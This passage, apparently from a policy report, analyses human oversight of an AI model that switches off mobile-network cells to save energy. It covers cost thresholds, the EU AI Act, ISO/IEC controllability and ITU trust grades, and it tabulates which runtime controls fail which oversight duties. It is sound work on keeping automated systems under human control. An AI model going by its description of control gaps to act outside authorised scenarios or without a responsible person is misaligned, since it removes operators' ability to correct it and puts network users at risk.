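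One objection to the argument from rare events is that the engineer has no record of floods either. Lisanne Bainbridge similarly argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people the hardest situations while taking away the practice that would prepare them. For energy saving, though, the engineer needs no special skill. Someone who has heard a flood warning knows that the cells should be on before any traffic measurement changes. The argument is therefore strong where people can get information that the model lacks and the safe response is simple. It is much weaker for a complicated repair that the staff on duty have never carried out.

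The network operator receives the saving, while users lose the coverage. The break-even rate for letting plans through when nobody answers, B / (B + H), therefore depends on whether H, the cost of a harmful plan, includes the users' losses. Suppose a sound plan again saves €4 (B), and a harmful one costs the operator €200 in refunds and its users €20,000.

| Costs counted in H | Break-even rate of harmful plans |
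|---|---|
| The network operator's only | About 1 in 51 |
| The operator's and the users' | About 1 in 5,000 |

A model that produces one harmful plan in 1,000 passes easily on the first calculation but fails on the second by a factor of five. More evidence about the model would not settle which calculation to use, because the disagreement is over whose losses count. This is the most convincing of the three grounds, but it does not show that an engineer should approve the plans. The engineer works for the network operator and may be under the same pressure to save money. Users need a say in the limits, through a regulator, a contract or a published coverage standard.

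Together, these points favour ending human approval of routine switch-offs once the test results justify it. Four decisions should remain with people: the savings target, the list of protected cells, any extension of the model to a new area, and the restart of a model that a person has stopped. These decisions are few, they can wait until office hours, and each involves a judgement about acceptable harm. A network could keep all four and still reach Level 4, where people share in setting its goals. It could not reach Level 5, where the system sets its own goals, so the real conflict between the two views is over Level 5.

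### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk (Article 14). Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a network operator cannot avoid this classification by adding an approval step, because human involvement does not change what a system is for.

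The high-risk category includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Under the draft guidelines, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, three conditions must all hold:

- The system is intended to be a safety component.
- Its use concerns the management and operation of the critical infrastructure in question.
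- A member state has designated the company using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The same model can therefore be high-risk at one network operator but not at another. Operators do not have to tell a vendor whether they have been designated, but they can require compliance in their purchase documents.

Under the first condition, the draft seems to exclude most network models. The European Commission gives fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example of a high-risk use, but treats AI that optimises a network or predicts its load as having no direct safety function. The energy-saving model does little beyond optimising the network and predicting its load.

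Examples from other sectors make the answer less certain. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while a traffic-flow platform that does not directly trigger changes is not. A system that warns an electricity grid's control room of a possible outage is also not high-risk, partly because the operator takes the precautions and the system does not act by itself, as a closed loop that switches cells off does. The draft classifies one system for finding anomalies in grid data as high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions, and a very similar one as not high-risk because a human operator checks what it finds. ETSI's requirement for runtime control comes from a similar scenario, anomaly detection in a closed loop, so a vendor of these models would have trouble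 saying which example applies.

The law changed after the Commission wrote the draft. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, redefined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one that would endanger people or property if it failed or malfunctioned. It excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

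A model that only saves energy is probably not high-risk, because the vendor can rely on the exclusion. If the model fails and switches off the only cell in a valley, nobody there can call an ambulance, and it is arguable whether this counts as endangering health and safety or the link is too indirect. In the grid examples, the Commission accepts that bad forecasts could affect the stability of the electricity supply but still finds no direct link to harm, which favours the vendor. The vendor's case is much stronger if a hard limit prevents the model from switching off any cell that has no neighbour covering the same area, because the model's failure could then no longer cut anyone off.

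The Act also classes AI as high-risk when it is part of a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment. The amendments narrow this rule for radio equipment. An assessment no longer counts if it is required only because of spectrum or interference risks that do not affect health and safety.

The dates have moved as well. As of December 2026 they are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including a duty to support staff's AI literacy, which the 2026 regulation reworded |
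| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Other high-risk systems in service before the rules apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The provision contains no guidance on whether retraining a model each month counts as such a change. It could also discourage improvements. After December 2027, a network operator with an old closed-box loop might put off adding a pause point for fear that the new design would bring the whole system under the Act.

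The 2026 regulation did not amend Article 14, so the delay affects when the article applies but not what it requires. A network operator with a borderline model should compare its product with the article's wording. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked. There is little technical guidance for this comparison yet. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the matching requirements, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

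### Standards on controllability and trust

An international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), deals with the controllability of automated AI systems in any industry. It is voluntary, and because it is not a harmonised standard, following it creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. It covers four areas, each of which matches a problem in the energy-saving loop:

- **Observing the system's state and how it changes.** 3GPP's activationStatus has two values, which cannot show that a function is halfway through stopping.
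- **Transferring control, and what the transfer costs.** An engineer who takes over all 120 cells at once has too little time to judge each one.
- **Reacting to uncertainty during the transfer.** At 02:00 nobody may know whether the model's last commands have reached the cells.
- **Verifying and validating the controls.** A monthly test finds faults that would otherwise appear in an emergency.

ETSI's list does not treat control this way, as something that passes from one party to another over a period of time. Its items are actions performed on a model, and they hardly mention the person who receives control.

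ITU has concentrated on trust. Its standards arm, ITU-T, has approved an overview of the subject as Recommendation Y.3060. The focus group's document, *Concepts and principles of trust for autonomous networks including IMT-2020 and beyond* (2024), is for information only. It defines trust as a measurable degree of confidence in letting a network govern itself with little or no human intervention. The party with authority, the *trustor*, has the network evaluated, preferably in a simulated copy, and receives the result as a percentage. The trustor then weighs this result with more subjective factors and chooses one of six grades.

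| Grade | What follows until the next evaluation |
|---|---|
| Fully trust | The network may run itself in all scenarios, all the time |
| Highly trust | It may do so in some scenarios, at specific times |
| Tend to trust | It may do so in a few scenarios, at specific times |
| Tend to distrust | The provider should improve it |
| Highly distrust | The provider should make critical improvements |
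| Fully distrust | The provider should rebuild it |

ITU calls for continuous or periodic evaluation after the network begins to run itself, so that the trustor can adjust the authorisation. This improves on the idea that supervision simply fades, because trust can go down as well as up. The grades "highly trust" and "tend to trust" resemble the gradual widening of a model's scope, though in 3GPP's format a network operator needs a workaround to limit both places and hours.

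The scheme has weaknesses too. ITU does not specify what percentage earns which grade, and a simulated copy contains only the emergencies its builders thought of. The definition of a trustor also uses "who/which" for the holder of the authority, so another piece of software could grant the authorisation. A network operator that wants human oversight from the scheme would have to add that the trustor is a person.

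### Duties that no runtime control meets

Besides Article 14, these documents contain duties that a network operator can compare with ETSI's controls. The ISO/IEC specification covers observing the system and transferring control. ETSI's governance requirements add a safety fallback, explanations of single decisions and of a model's overall behaviour, and bias detection. ITU adds authorisation by scenario and time, re-evaluation, and accountability, meaning that the network and its providers explain, justify and take responsibility for decisions. Of these duties, only the AI Act's duty on staff literacy is law, and it already applies to every company that provides or uses an AI system, whatever the risk.

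| Duty | Activation and deactivation | Pause | Scheduling | Bypass | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the system's state | On or off only | The held output | No | No | The diverted output |
| Transfer control to a person | Partly | Yes, until a time limit expires | No | No | Yes, for diverted cases |
| Move to a safe alternative | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Run only where and when authorised | Where | No | When | Partly | No |
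| Explain decisions | No | No | No | No | No |
| Detect unfair effects | No | No | No | No | No |
| Evaluate the model again | No | No | No | No | No |
| Take responsibility | No | No | No | No | No |
| Support staff's AI literacy | No | No | No | No | No |

Deactivation only partly transfers control, because it takes the decision away from the model without giving it to anyone. Bypass can lead to a safe alternative if a fixed rule keeps the bypassed cells on, but it leaves the other cells unchanged. No control by itself turns cells back on after the model has switched them off, so even the row on safe alternatives makes the controls look better than they are.

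None of the controls meets any of the last five duties, and adding more of the same kind would not change that. An explanation has to come from the model or a tool built around it. A control that diverts an output may pass on an explanation that came with it, but does not create one.

Unfair effects are particularly easy to miss. The energy-saving model switches off quiet cells, and the same cells tend to be quiet every night. If 40 of the 120 cells account for nearly all the switch-offs, the people who live there bear nearly all the risk of lost coverage, while the savings go to all customers through their bills or to shareholders. Each switch-off may seem defensible to an engineer who reviews it in isolation. The pattern appears only when an analyst adds up a few months of logs by district, which is not the night shift's job. The network operator could then spread the risk more evenly by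 limiting how many nights a month any one cell may be off.

Each evaluation needs to be dated, and someone needs the authority to refuse authorisation. An authorisation should name the model version it covers and expire when that version is replaced or after a set number of months, whichever comes first. Otherwise the next version, which may have been trained on different data, keeps the previous version's trust grade without being evaluated.

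The amended Article 4 requires companies to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of the setting in which they use the system, but not to guarantee any particular level. A general online course about AI might satisfy the wording, but it would not teach an engineer that 40 cells stay off after the model stops. An hour with the actual controls on a quiet night, with a few cells deliberately left off, would be far more useful.

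Responsibility is the hardest duty to meet with software, because a log can show who pressed a button but not who should have pressed it. The network operator has to settle that in advance by naming a person for each decision it reserves for people. The person who sets the savings target should also receive the monthly figures on lost coverage, so that they see both the saving and the harm.
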